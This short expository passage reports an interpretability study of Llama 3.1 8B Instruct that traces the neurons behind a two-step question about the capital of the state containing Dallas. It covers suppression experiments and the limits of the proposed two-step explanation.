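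Arora and colleagues found some composition in an ordinary model. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as one would expect if it first identifies the state and then its capital. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. But changing the group for the general idea of a state didn't alter the model's top answer, and the two-step account doesn't cover the other 234 neurons. They could belong to the same two steps, to a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or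 to rules unrelated to either.
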